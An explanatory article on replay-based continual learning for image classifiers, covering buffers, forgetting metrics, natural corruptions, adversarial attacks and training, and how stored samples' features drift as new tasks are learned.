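# Robustness of replay-based continual learning to natural noise, adversarial noise and feature drift

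## What are replay, noise and feature drift in continual learning?

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks without full access to data from earlier tasks. A neural network trained this way tends to lose its earlier skills quickly, because weight updates that help with the new task can move the weights away from values that worked for the old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) explains that the same network can learn two tasks well if training interleaves their data, so a lack of capacity is not the cause. Replay approximates this interleaving by keeping a few samples from earlier tasks and mixing them into later training.

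Most work on replay measures how well the network still classifies clean images. Cameras in the field also produce blurred, foggy and badly lit images, and someone may deliberately alter an image to make the network misclassify it. How well the network can apply its retained knowledge to such noisy images is a separate question, and the terms for it come from both continual learning and research on adversarial attacks.

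### The standard experiment

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, with 5,000 training images per class. *Rethinking Experience Replay* (2020) and *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) both split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each. In the dataset's class order, airplane and automobile come first, then bird and cat, and so on. The network trains on the 10,000 images of one task, then loses access to all but those it has stored and moves to the next task.

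How hard this is depends on what the network knows at test time. In the task-incremental setting it knows which task an image belongs to. Given a photograph from task two, it only has to decide between bird and cat. In the class-incremental setting nobody supplies the task, and the network must choose among all ten classes. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) describes the extra burden as having to infer the task as well as solve it. The trouble is with pairs like cat and dog. They sit in different tasks, so the network never sees full training sets of both at the same time, and yet it has to tell them apart. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LibContinual*, write the two problems as different functions: from an image and a task number to that task's labels, or from an image alone to the union of all labels. (There is also a domain-incremental setting, where the labels stay the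 same and the inputs change, as when a car learns to drive in new weather.)

Suppose a network learns five tasks of two classes each, and ends up classifying the last task perfectly but knowing nothing about the first four. In the class-incremental setting, it will assign every image to one of the last two classes, so its average accuracy over the five tasks is 20%. In the task-incremental setting, it only has to choose between two classes on each task, so guessing gets half of the forgotten tasks' images right and its average is (100 + 4 × 50)/5 = 60%. A task-incremental score of 60% can therefore reflect the same amount of forgetting as a class-incremental score of 20%, and scores from the two settings should not be ranked together.

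Experiments also differ in how often the network sees each image. Offline training makes many passes over a task's data (Buzzega and colleagues use 50 on CIFAR-10), while online training makes only one. A single pass is arguably closer to a real data stream. But Buzzega and colleagues object that one pass may not be enough to learn a hard task, in which case a low final score reflects underfitting as well as forgetting.

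### Replay and the buffer

Write $\theta$ for the network's weights. Van de Ven and colleagues give the replay objective as a sum of two losses, which may carry different weights. With $\lambda$ as the weight on the second, it reads

$$\ell_{\text{total}}(\theta) = \ell_{\text{current}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{replay}}(\theta).$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on samples from the current task. The second is the same loss on samples from the memory buffer, which has a fixed size. With $\lambda = 1$, both kinds of sample count equally.

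In practice this takes very little code. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, draw ten samples from the current task and ten at random from the buffer, combine them in one batch, and take a single gradient step. The step follows the average of the two gradients, so the old tasks get half the weight however small the buffer is.

Replay can show the network each stored sample far more often than each new one. Suppose a buffer holds 200 images, a new task has 10,000, and every batch draws equally from both. One pass over the new task also draws 10,000 times from the buffer, so the network sees each stored image about 50 times and each new image once. After 50 passes, it has seen each stored image about 2,500 times. The obvious danger is memory overfitting, where the network fits the few stored samples so closely that they no longer represent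 the rest of their class.

Not every method stores the image with its label. Dark Experience Replay, the method that Buzzega and colleagues propose, replaces the label with the network's logits, meaning the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. In place of the loss on stored labels it penalises the squared distance between the old logits $z$ and the present ones $h_\theta(x)$:

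$$\ell_{\text{current}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\mathcal{M}}\big[\lVert z - h_\theta(x)\rVert_2^2\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the buffer and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A variant, DER++, stores labels as well as logits and adds the loss on the stored labels as a third term.

Replay methods commonly use reservoir sampling to choose which images the buffer holds. It works without information about where tasks begin or how long the stream will be. The first $m$ samples fill a buffer with $m$ slots. When the $n$-th sample arrives after that, the procedure draws a random whole number from 1 to $n$. If the number is $m$ or less, the new sample overwrites the slot with that number. Otherwise, the procedure discards the new sample.

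This gives every sample so far the same chance of being in the buffer, namely $m/n$. For the newest sample that is immediate, since $m$ of the $n$ possible draws admit it. For an older one, assume its chance was $m/(n-1)$ before the draw. It loses its slot only if the draw hits exactly that slot, which happens with probability $1/n$, so it survives with probability $(n-1)/n$. Multiplying gives

$$\frac{m}{n-1}\cdot\frac{n-1}{n} = \frac{m}{n}.$$

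The buffer is thus always a uniform random sample of the examples seen so far, which is why *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) uses the procedure. With 200 slots and a single pass over CIFAR-10, the buffer holds about 100 images per class after the first task, 50 after the second and 20 at the end.

Sampling that is uniform on average can still produce an unbalanced buffer. With only ten slots for ten classes, the chance that a given class is missing at the end is about $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. With 200 slots, it is negligible. For very small buffers, Chaudhry and colleagues also describe a ring buffer, which reserves the same number of slots for every class and keeps the last few samples of each. The drawback is that its old samples never change, so training repeats the same images for longer.

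### Average accuracy and forgetting

Let $a_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on the test samples of task $j$ after the model has finished training on task $i$. Chaudhry and colleagues define average accuracy after the last of $T$ tasks as

$$A_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j}.$$

Forgetting on task $j$ is the best accuracy the model had on that task at any earlier point, minus its accuracy at the end. The average runs over all tasks except the last, which the model has had no time to forget:

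$$F_T = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{l<T} a_{l,j} - a_{T,j}\Big).$$

Here is an invented example with three tasks.

| Accuracy (%) | on task 1 | on task 2 | on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| after training on task 1 | 96 | – | – |
| after training on task 2 | 72 | 90 | – |
| after training on task 3 | 60 | 78 | 93 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, (60 + 78 + 93)/3 = 77%. Task 1 fell from a best of 96% to 60% and task 2 from a best of 90% to 78%, so average forgetting is (36 + 12)/2 = 24 points.

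Neither average accuracy nor forgetting is enough alone. As van de Ven and colleagues point out, a model that scores 0% on its first task and 100% on its second has the same average accuracy as one with the opposite scores, although the first model forgets everything and the second learns nothing new. Forgetting can also be low because a model never learned the task well. If the model in the table had reached only 65% on task 1 and ended at 60%, its forgetting on that task would be 5 points instead of 36, even though its final accuracy would be no higher. Any training method that makes new tasks harder to learn can lower forgetting in this way, and adversarial training may be one such method.

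In the class-incremental setting, part of the drop on task 1 also comes from classification getting harder as classes are added. On CIFAR-10, the network has to distinguish two classes after task 1 and ten by the end. Even a network with access to all the data would probably show some of this drop.

The same two formulas apply to noisy images if each $a_{i,j}$ is measured on altered test samples. Accuracy on unaltered samples is called clean accuracy, and accuracy on adversarially perturbed samples is called robust accuracy.

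### Natural corruption

Natural corruption is image damage that nobody aimed at the model. The usual test for it on CIFAR-10 is CIFAR-10-C, an edition of the corruption benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built with algorithms that imitate real damage. It has 19 corruption types in four families:

- noise: Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle noise
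- blur: defocus, frosted-glass, motion, zoom and Gaussian blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog, brightness and spatter (rain or mud on the lens)
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression and saturation

The 19 types each come in five severities, which makes 95 damaged versions of the test images. Fifteen of the types form the main benchmark. Hendrycks and Dietterich provide the other four (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) so that researchers can tune a method without using the main benchmark. Some studies report on 15 types and others on all 19, so their averages are not quite comparable. *Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* (Khan, Bouaynaya and Rasool, 2022) uses all 19 on class-incremental learners and plots the clean images as severity zero.

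CIFAR-10-C is for testing only. A network trained on fog may improve on fog and little else, and its score would then overstate its robustness to corruptions it was not trained on. The benchmark measures average accuracy on corruptions chosen without regard to the classifier. Adversarial robustness concerns accuracy under the worst possible change within a small size limit, and the gap between average and worst-case accuracy is much larger than one might expect.

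### Adversarial perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small input change that somebody computes in order to make a model err. The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss on image $x$ with true label $y$. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The attack uses the gradient with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$, whose entries tell for each pixel value whether raising it would raise the loss. FGSM moves every pixel value by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction:

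$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

A linear classifier with two inputs shows how the attack works. It computes the score $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with weights $w = (3, -2)$, and answers $+1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. The input $x = (0.5,\ 0.6)$ has true label $+1$ and score $1.5 - 1.2 = 0.3$, so the classifier is right. With the logistic loss $L = \log(1 + e^{-ys})$, the gradient with respect to $x$ is a negative number times $yw$. For $y = +1$, its signs are therefore $(-, +)$, the opposite of the weights' signs. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attack changes the input to $x_{\text{adv}} = (0.4,\ 0.7)$. The new score is $1.2 - 1.4 = -0.2$, so the classifier wrongly answers $-1$.

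The score fell by $\varepsilon(|w_1| + |w_2|) = 0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, the largest drop that any change of this size can cause. FGSM therefore finds the worst-case change for a linear classifier. Random noise that moves each input up or down by 0.1 has four possible combinations, which change the score by $+0.5$, $+0.1$, $-0.1$ and $-0.5$. Only the last one causes an error.

The gap between worst-case and random noise widens as the number of inputs $n$ grows. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that the worst-case change in the score grows in proportion to $n$, because every input pushes the score in the same direction. Random contributions mostly cancel, so their sum typically grows only like $\sqrt{n}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values, so for a linear classifier with weights of equal size, the worst-case perturbation would move the score about 55 times as far as typical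 random noise of the same strength per pixel. A network may therefore tolerate visible sensor noise but fail on a change no human would notice, and good scores on CIFAR-10-C don't show that it can withstand attacks.

### Stronger attacks

A deep network is only roughly linear around an image, and one large step along the first gradient can miss the most damaging spot. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

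$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^k + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, such as those that change no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$. The projection $\Pi$ moves the image back to the nearest allowed point when a step overshoots. When the limit applies to each pixel value separately, projection is the same as clipping. In the example above with $\alpha = 0.04$, the steps lead from $(0.5, 0.6)$ to $(0.46, 0.64)$, then to $(0.42, 0.68)$, then to $(0.38, 0.72)$, which the projection clips to $(0.4, 0.7)$. FGSM gives the same result because a linear classifier's gradient never changes direction. On a curved loss surface the two attacks give different results, and PGD usually does more harm. PGD-20 means PGD with 20 steps. The attack often starts from a random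 point inside the allowed set, and an attacker can repeat it from several starting points.

PGD can get stuck and miss damaging perturbations when a network's gradients carry little information about where the loss rises. To guard against this, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020, an ensemble of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth tries random square-shaped changes and checks the network's output, without using gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore usually lower than under PGD-20 with the same $\varepsilon$, and much lower for networks with uninformative gradients.

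Robustness results also depend on which model's gradients the attacker uses. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the tested model and computes the perturbation on it. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on another model and hopes that it carries over, as it often does between networks that learned the same classes. Khan and colleagues use transfer attacks, computing perturbed images on a separate VGG16 network and then showing them to continual learners with a different architecture. Every learner is tested on the same images, which makes comparison simple. However, a learner may do well merely because it differs from VGG16, and its accuracy could be far lower against an attack that uses its own gradients.

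Continual learning makes adversarial robustness harder to measure because the tested model keeps changing. If an experimenter computes perturbed images after task 1 and reuses them after task 5, they become a transfer attack from an earlier version of the model. If robust accuracy on them rises, the model may have become harder to attack, or it may only have changed since the images were computed.

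### Adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training on perturbed samples with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed perturbation $\delta$ with the highest loss, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by finding weights that make that loss low. In practice, each training step runs PGD on the current batch and then updates the weights on the perturbed images. With ten attack steps, this takes roughly eleven times the computation of ordinary training.

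For the linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution, and the training loss becomes $\log(1 + e^{\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 - ys})$, where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. In the example, $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ was 0.5, so a score of 0.3 is no longer enough. Training pushes the classifier towards scores above 0.5 on every positive sample, or towards smaller weights. In a deep network, this training likewise favours robust features, which are input patterns that still predict the label after any allowed perturbation.

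To combine this with replay, Mi, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, keep the min-max form and draw the samples from the current task and the buffer together:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_t\cup\mathcal{M}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}_t$ is the data of task $t$ and $f_\theta$ the network's output. One can also perturb the stored samples alone and leave the new ones clean. The two procedures look alike in code and pose different problems to the network, since the first also makes the new task harder to learn.

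### Feature drift and concept drift

A classifier network first turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, its features $\phi_\theta(x)$, and then computes the class scores from them in a last layer. Feature drift is the change in those numbers for an unchanged image as training updates the weights. Between the end of task $s$ and the end of task $t$ one can measure it as

$$\lVert \phi_{\theta_t}(x) - \phi_{\theta_s}(x)\rVert.$$

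Concept drift is a change in the data. The images may come from a new distribution (winter roads after summer roads), or the right label for a given kind of image may change; some authors reserve the term for the second case. Concept drift and feature drift are easy to tell apart in principle, because feature drift stops when the weights are frozen, even if the data keep changing, and can continue during training when the data stream is fixed. But concept drift can cause feature drift. When split CIFAR-10 switches from birds and cats to deer and dogs, training on the new images changes the weights, which changes the features of every stored airplane image.

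Feature drift can occur without forgetting. If the features of all images rotate together and the last layer rotates with them, every class score stays the same. Drift is harmful when the last layer does not adjust to the moved features, or when the features of two classes begin to overlap.

Noise moves features too, by another route. Let $\tilde{x}$ be a noisy copy of $x$. The distance between the features of the clean image at the end of task $s$ and those of the noisy one at the end of task $t$ splits exactly into two parts:

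$$\phi_{\theta_t}(\tilde{x}) - \phi_{\theta_s}(x) = \big[\phi_{\theta_t}(x) - \phi_{\theta_s}(x)\big] + \big[\phi_{\theta_t}(\tilde{x}) - \phi_{\theta_t}(x)\big].$$

The first bracket is feature drift, and the second is the current network's sensitivity to noise. If the network now misclassifies an old image in fog, the cause may be either one alone, or two shifts that would each have been harmless but together produce the error. An experiment that reports only final accuracy on foggy images cannot distinguish these causes.

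### Where noise enters

Noise can reach a replay-based learner in three places. One is the test input, where noise does not change the weights and shows how much the trained network tolerates. CIFAR-10-C and most attack experiments add noise here.

Noise in the current training samples affects the weights and also gets into the buffer, since reservoir sampling admits good and bad samples at the same rate. If a tenth of the samples in the stream have wrong labels or damaged images, on average 20 of 200 stored samples will too. Adversarial training is the one case in which the trainer adds this noise on purpose.

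The third place is the buffer, where samples can be faulty from the start, go out of date, or be tampered with after storage. Faults there affect training more than the same faults in the stream. In the earlier example, with 200 stored images and 50 passes over a new task, a mislabelled image in the buffer enters training about 2,500 times during that task, compared with 50 times for one in the new data. By then the original training set is gone, and few correct images of the class remain to counteract it.

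## How do the features of stored samples change as new tasks are learned?

Replay limits feature drift only indirectly. It penalises wrong predictions on the stored images, but their features can still change in any way that keeps the predictions correct.

### What happens when a new class arrives

*New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues, 2021) reports that much of the damage happens in the first few updates after a task switch. Suppose a network has learned airplanes and automobiles, whose features form two separate clusters, and then receives its first images of birds and cats. It has not yet learned to separate birds from the old classes, so their features land near the old clusters or between them. *Learning Equi-angular Representations for Online Continual Learning* (2024) describes the same bias of new classes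 towards existing ones.

The usual loss then has a side effect on the old classes. The last layer (the head) holds one weight vector $w_c$ per class and gives an image with features $\phi$ the score $w_c\cdot\phi$. The network turns the scores into probabilities $p_c$. With $y_c = 1$ for the true class and 0 for the others, the gradients of the cross-entropy loss are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c} = (p_c - y_c)\,\phi, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi} = \sum_c (p_c - y_c)\,w_c.$$

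Suppose the weight vectors are $(3, 0)$ for airplane, $(-3, 0)$ for automobile and $(0, 0)$ for the two untrained classes. A bird image with features $(1, 1)$ gets scores of 3, −3, 0 and 0, so the network gives airplane a probability of 0.91 and bird only 0.05. A gradient step of size 0.5 moves the airplane vector away from the bird, from $(3, 0)$ to about $(2.55, -0.45)$. Because the bird's features are close to those of the airplanes, this step also moves the airplane vector away from its own class.

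A stored airplane in the same batch, with features $(1, 0)$, pulls the other way, but only weakly, because the network already gives the correct class a probability of 0.91, leaving an error of 0.09. The bird's push on the airplane vector therefore has a coefficient almost ten times as large as the stored airplane's pull.

Training also moves the features. For the bird, the second gradient is about $(2.7, 0)$, so its features shift left, away from the airplane vector. Training can only do this by changing weights that all images share, so airplanes with similar features tend to shift left too.

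Caccia and colleagues ran an experiment on split CIFAR-10 with 20 stored images per class. At several points during the second task, they projected the features and the head's class vectors into a common plane. At the start, the vectors of the old classes sat among their own samples. After 100 updates under ordinary replay, the vectors were far from those samples. By the end of the task, the samples formed clusters again, but the class vectors still did not line up with them.

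### Separate losses for new and stored samples

The remedy that Caccia and colleagues propose is experience replay with asymmetric cross-entropy, or ER-ACE. It changes which classes compete for an image. Let $\mathcal{L}_{ce}(X, C)$ be the cross-entropy loss on the samples $X$ when only the classes in $C$ enter the probabilities. The ER-ACE loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{ce}(X^{\text{buffer}},\, C_{\text{old}}\cup C_{\text{new}}) + \mathcal{L}_{ce}(X^{\text{new}},\, C_{\text{new}}),$$

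where $C_{\text{new}}$ holds the classes in the incoming batch and $C_{\text{old}}$ the earlier classes that are absent from it. In code, this means setting the old classes' scores to a very large negative number for the incoming samples. It adds no computation worth mentioning.

In the example, the bird is now compared only with cat, and each class gets a probability of one half. The airplane vector receives no gradient from the bird. The bird and cat vectors move apart, but the bird's features do not change in this first step because both vectors are still zero. The network learns to tell birds from airplanes through the replayed samples, which are still compared against every class. As birds enter the buffer, replaying them does push the airplane vector away from their features, but by then the network has begun to represent birds with distinct features.

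The replay half of the loss has to include all classes. SS-IL, an earlier method, restricts the classes in both halves, so its loss never compares a new class with an old one. In the online experiments of Caccia and colleagues, SS-IL did worse than chance on the task it was learning.

Final accuracies on split CIFAR-10 after a single pass show a large gain for ER-ACE, though its size depends on whether training also uses data augmentation, meaning randomly altered copies of the images:

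| Stored images per class | Replay, no augmentation | ER-ACE, no augmentation | Replay, augmentation | ER-ACE, augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.7% | 35.6% | 28.4% | 35.1% |
| 20 | 26.7% | 42.6% | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 52.2% | 49.4% | 53.7% |

With 20 images per class, the advantage shrinks from 16 points to 3 once both methods use augmentation. Augmentation mainly adds variety to the few stored images and does not change which classes compete at a task boundary. So a good part of ordinary replay's deficit in the first comparison is probably due to memory overfitting, or to overfitting and drift together, rather than to abrupt drift alone.

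An ablation by Caccia and colleagues gives better evidence for the mechanism. It uses a variant that trains on distances between features, pulling samples of one class together and pushing other samples away. When new samples pushed away samples of all other classes, final accuracy with 20 images per class was 28.5%, close to that of ordinary replay. When they pushed away only samples of other incoming classes, accuracy rose to 41.9% and forgetting fell from 56.7 to 33.6 points.

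Class imbalance is an alternative explanation, since new images outnumber replayed images of each old class. Caccia and colleagues tested it by increasing the number of replayed images per batch by 10 with each new task, so that all classes appeared equally often. With 20 stored images per class, ordinary replay still reached only 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for SS-IL, which suggests that imbalance is not the main problem. With 100 stored images per class, the difference fell to about one point, which is consistent with larger buffers being able to repair the initial damage.

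### How a network can fit the buffer and lose the class

A network can classify every stored image correctly and still misclassify many other images of the same class. In a simple example, a layer turns each image into two features, and a head answers "airplane" if the first feature is positive and "deer" otherwise. The buffer holds airplanes A and B but not airplanes C to F. Then deer G and H arrive, with features among those of the airplanes. Training changes the layer to classify the deer correctly, so that the first feature becomes its old value minus 1.5 times the second.

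| Image | Features before | Features after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stored airplane | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | airplane |
| B, stored airplane | (3, 1) | (1.5, 1) | airplane |
| C, unstored airplane | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | airplane |
| D, unstored airplane | (2, 1) | (0.5, 1) | airplane |
| E, unstored airplane | (2, 2) | (−1, 2) | deer |
| F, unstored airplane | (1, 1) | (−0.5, 1) | deer |
| G, new deer | (1, 2) | (−2, 2) | deer |
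| H, new deer | (2, 3) | (−2.5, 3) | deer |

The network correctly classifies all four images it can train on (A, B, G and H) but misclassifies half of the unstored airplanes. If the first feature instead became its old value minus the second feature, plus 0.5, the head would classify all eight images correctly. But this better update has an average logistic loss of 0.28 on the four training images, against 0.13 for the update in the table. The worse update has the lower training loss because the loss no longer includes E and F.

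Image D is now more vulnerable to noise. The model still classifies it correctly, but its score has fallen from 2 to 0.5. Fog or an attack that lowers the score by 1 would have been harmless before the model learned the deer class, but would now cause an error.

*Rehearsal revealed* (Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars, 2021) examined this memory overfitting in real networks on split MNIST (handwritten digits), split CIFAR-10 and the first five tasks of split miniImageNet, with 50 to 100 stored images per task. On miniImageNet, after the network had learned later tasks, the loss on the first task's stored images was practically zero, while the loss on its test images had risen. Gradient norms likewise stayed small on the stored images but grew on the test images as the network learned more tasks.

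Chaudhry and colleagues had earlier also seen networks memorise tiny buffers, yet replay still improved accuracy on old test images. They suggested that training on the new task acts as a regulariser for the old one. Verwimp and colleagues also found that replay helps, raising average accuracy over training without replay by 60 points on MNIST, 9 on CIFAR-10 and 7 on miniImageNet. But they object that the regularising effect was shown on rotated versions of the same digits, where the tasks have much in common. When tasks are dissimilar, they argue, training on the new task moves the weights towards a region where the buffer represents the old task poorly.

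Verwimp and colleagues located the solution that replay finds by measuring the loss along straight lines between weight settings. Let $w_1$ be the weights after the first task and $w_2$ those after the second. Along the line $(1-\alpha)w_1 + \alpha w_2$, the first task's loss rose steadily, with no barrier. If $w_2$ lay in a separate low-loss region, we would expect the loss to rise and then fall. They conclude that replay keeps the network in the low-loss region it found for the first task, but near the edge. The stored images misplace that edge, so a solution just inside it for the buffer can lie outside it for the whole class.

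If that is right, a few updates on the buffer alone after each task should move the weights back inside and help, even though they train the model further on images it has already memorised. With 100 stored images in total, these extra steps raised accuracy from 72.9% to 82.3% on MNIST and from 25.7% to 29.8% on miniImageNet. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose only from 46.7% to 47.4%, well within the spread between runs. The results therefore support this surprising prediction on two datasets but offer little evidence for it on the third.

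Abrupt drift and memory overfitting also seem to worsen each other. Caccia and colleagues compared the features of each stored image with those of the most similar held-out image of its class. The similarity was low for early tasks under ordinary replay but stayed high under ER-ACE.

### Deep and shallow forgetting

In the airplane example, the drifted features $(\phi_1, \phi_2)$ still contain everything needed to separate airplanes from deer, but the head uses them wrongly. A new head that computes $\phi_1 + 0.5\phi_2 + 0.5$ would classify all eight images correctly.

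Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, call a loss of accuracy in the network's own answers shallow forgetting, and a loss of separability in the features deep forgetting. Let $a_{i,j}$ again be the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$, and let $a^{*}_{i,j}$ be the accuracy of a linear probe, a new linear classifier that the experimenter trains on the frozen features. Then

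$$F^{\text{shallow}}_{i,j} = a_{j,j} - a_{i,j}, \qquad F^{\text{deep}}_{i,j} = a^{*}_{j,j} - a^{*}_{i,j}.$$

Both compare with the accuracy right after task $j$, not with the best accuracy ever reached.

Lanzillotta and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and CUB-200 (photographs of birds), each split into ten tasks, and varied the share of old data in the buffer. A small buffer removed most deep forgetting. Shallow forgetting fell much more slowly as the buffer grew, and the gap between the two closed only when the buffer held nearly all the old data. The gap was widest when all tasks shared one output head and much smaller in the task-incremental setting, where each task has its own. Pretrained networks showed hardly any deep forgetting, even with very little replay.

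Replay does not always preserve the features, though. In one ablation on CIFAR-100, split into four tasks, the network had only ten features before the head, which is unusually few for 100 classes. With 5% of the old data replayed, shallow forgetting was 52.3 points and deep forgetting was 26.2 points in the class-incremental setting. Half of the loss was therefore in the features, and a new head would not have recovered it.

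A small buffer can fail to train a correct head even if the features are separable, because the stored samples may not reflect the full covariance of a class, which describes how much its features vary and in which directions. Suppose all stored samples have the same value along some direction $v$, so that $v\cdot\phi = k$, where $\phi$ is a sample's feature vector. Then the head can add $c\,(v\cdot\phi - k)$ to a class score for any number $c$ without changing the score of any stored sample, so the buffer does not determine $c$. The score of an unstored sample with a different value along $v$ can therefore change by any amount.

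The two stored airplanes, A and B, have such a direction in their original positions $(2, 0)$ and $(3, 1)$. The first feature minus the second is 2 for both of them and 0 for E and F. Adding $c\,(\phi_1 - \phi_2 - 2)$ to the airplane score therefore leaves the scores of A and B unchanged and lowers those of E and F by $2c$. With $c = 1.5$, the head misclassifies both E and F.

Real buffers have many directions in which the stored features of a class do not vary, because the covariance of $n$ samples has rank at most $n-1$. A buffer with five percent of CIFAR-100 holds 25 images per class, so the stored features of each class vary in at most 24 independent directions, out of 512 in a standard ResNet-18.

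Long training makes this worse through neural collapse. Late in training, the features of each class converge towards their class mean, and the head's weight vectors line up with the means. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that the collapse was stronger with smaller buffers. The stored features of a class then lie almost on a single point, while the rest of the class remains spread out. The stored class means also end up too far from the centre. To separate these two errors, the researchers built linear classifiers for TinyImageNet from the true class means and covariances, then replaced these with estimates from the buffer. Estimating either the means or the covariances from the buffer lowered accuracy. When both came from the buffer, the classifier did worse than the network's own head.

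That last result limits the usefulness of low deep forgetting. The experimenter trains the linear probe on the full old data, which a continual learner no longer has. The probe shows that the features contain the information, but a learner with only its buffer may be unable to use it.

The paper also gives a theory of how the features change, which measures the separability of two classes as the squared distance between their means divided by their total variance. Without replay, the means of old classes leave the subspace that the current classes span, and weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, gradually erases what is left. Each step multiplies the mean by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. At the settings for CIFAR-100 ($\eta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.0001$, and about 15,600 steps per task), the mean would shrink by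 roughly 14% per task. The theory predicts that any amount of replay keeps separability above zero. However, it describes the limit of very long training and assumes that the old features are a mixture of the no-replay and full-replay cases. Even above zero, separability can be too low to classify well.

### Forgetting with a complete buffer

*Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (Ding, Xu and Ji, 2026) proves that a network can forget even if it replays all the old data, so a small buffer is not always the cause of forgetting. In the paper's model, each image consists of a signal that determines the label, with strength $\alpha_m$ in task $m$, and random noise unrelated to the label. Noise here means whatever else is in the picture, such as the background, and not damage from a camera. A small one-layer network can lower its training loss by learning the signal or by memorising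 the noise in individual images.

What decides the outcome for task $k$ after $m$ tasks is, in essence, the ratio

$$\frac{\sum_{p=1}^{m}\alpha_p^3\,A_{p,k}}{(\sigma\sqrt{d})^3},$$

where $A_{p,k}$ says how similar the signals of tasks $p$ and $k$ are, $\sigma$ is the noise level and $d$ the input dimension. If the ratio is large enough, the network still classifies task $k$ correctly. In a certain range of smaller values it learns task $k$ at first and later falls to nearly chance level, although training includes all of task $k$'s data throughout. Each new task adds images whose noise the network can memorise, and these contributions can outweigh a weak signal.

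Because signal strength is cubed, tasks with strong signals contribute much more. For example, if task $k$ has a signal of strength 1 and another task has a signal of strength 2 and a similarity of 0.5 to task $k$, then task $k$'s own signal contributes 1 and the other task's contributes $2^3 \times 0.5 = 4$. The conditions for a task that the network fails to learn at first also give more weight to earlier tasks, so Ding and colleagues recommend putting tasks with strong signals first.

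These results hold for binary tasks in the task-incremental setting, with an idealised network and an unlimited buffer. They don't show how often real image classifiers are in the bad range. *Layerwise Proximal Replay* offers some empirical support for the general point, as it found that replay training remained unstable even when the buffer stored every previous example. Making the hidden activations of past data change only gradually improved accuracy. This suggests that some harm comes from the path the network takes during training, which a larger buffer does not fix.

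### Early drift and the direction of later drift

The features of old samples do not change at random. In *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions of Representation Change in Continual Learning*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked a fixed set of images from the first task through later training with replay, using four pretrained networks of different designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

First they recorded how the features moved during the second task, and found the 8 to 24 directions that best captured this movement across six training runs. Then they asked how much of the later movement, in other runs, lay in the same directions. Let each row of $D$ be the movement of one image's features, minus the average movement of all the images, and let the columns of $U$ be the chosen directions. The coverage is

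$$C(D, U) = \frac{\lVert DU\rVert_F^2}{\lVert D\rVert_F^2},$$

the share of squared movement that falls within the chosen directions. If two images move by $(3, 1)$ and $(-3, -1)$, the total is 20 and the first axis accounts for 18, so its coverage is 90%.

The early directions covered more of the movement than random subspaces of the same size at every later task, in all eight combinations of network and dataset. Deng and colleagues matched the random subspaces for overlap with the directions the head uses, so this overlap alone does not explain the difference. The pattern also held in 859 of the 864 single training steps they sampled.

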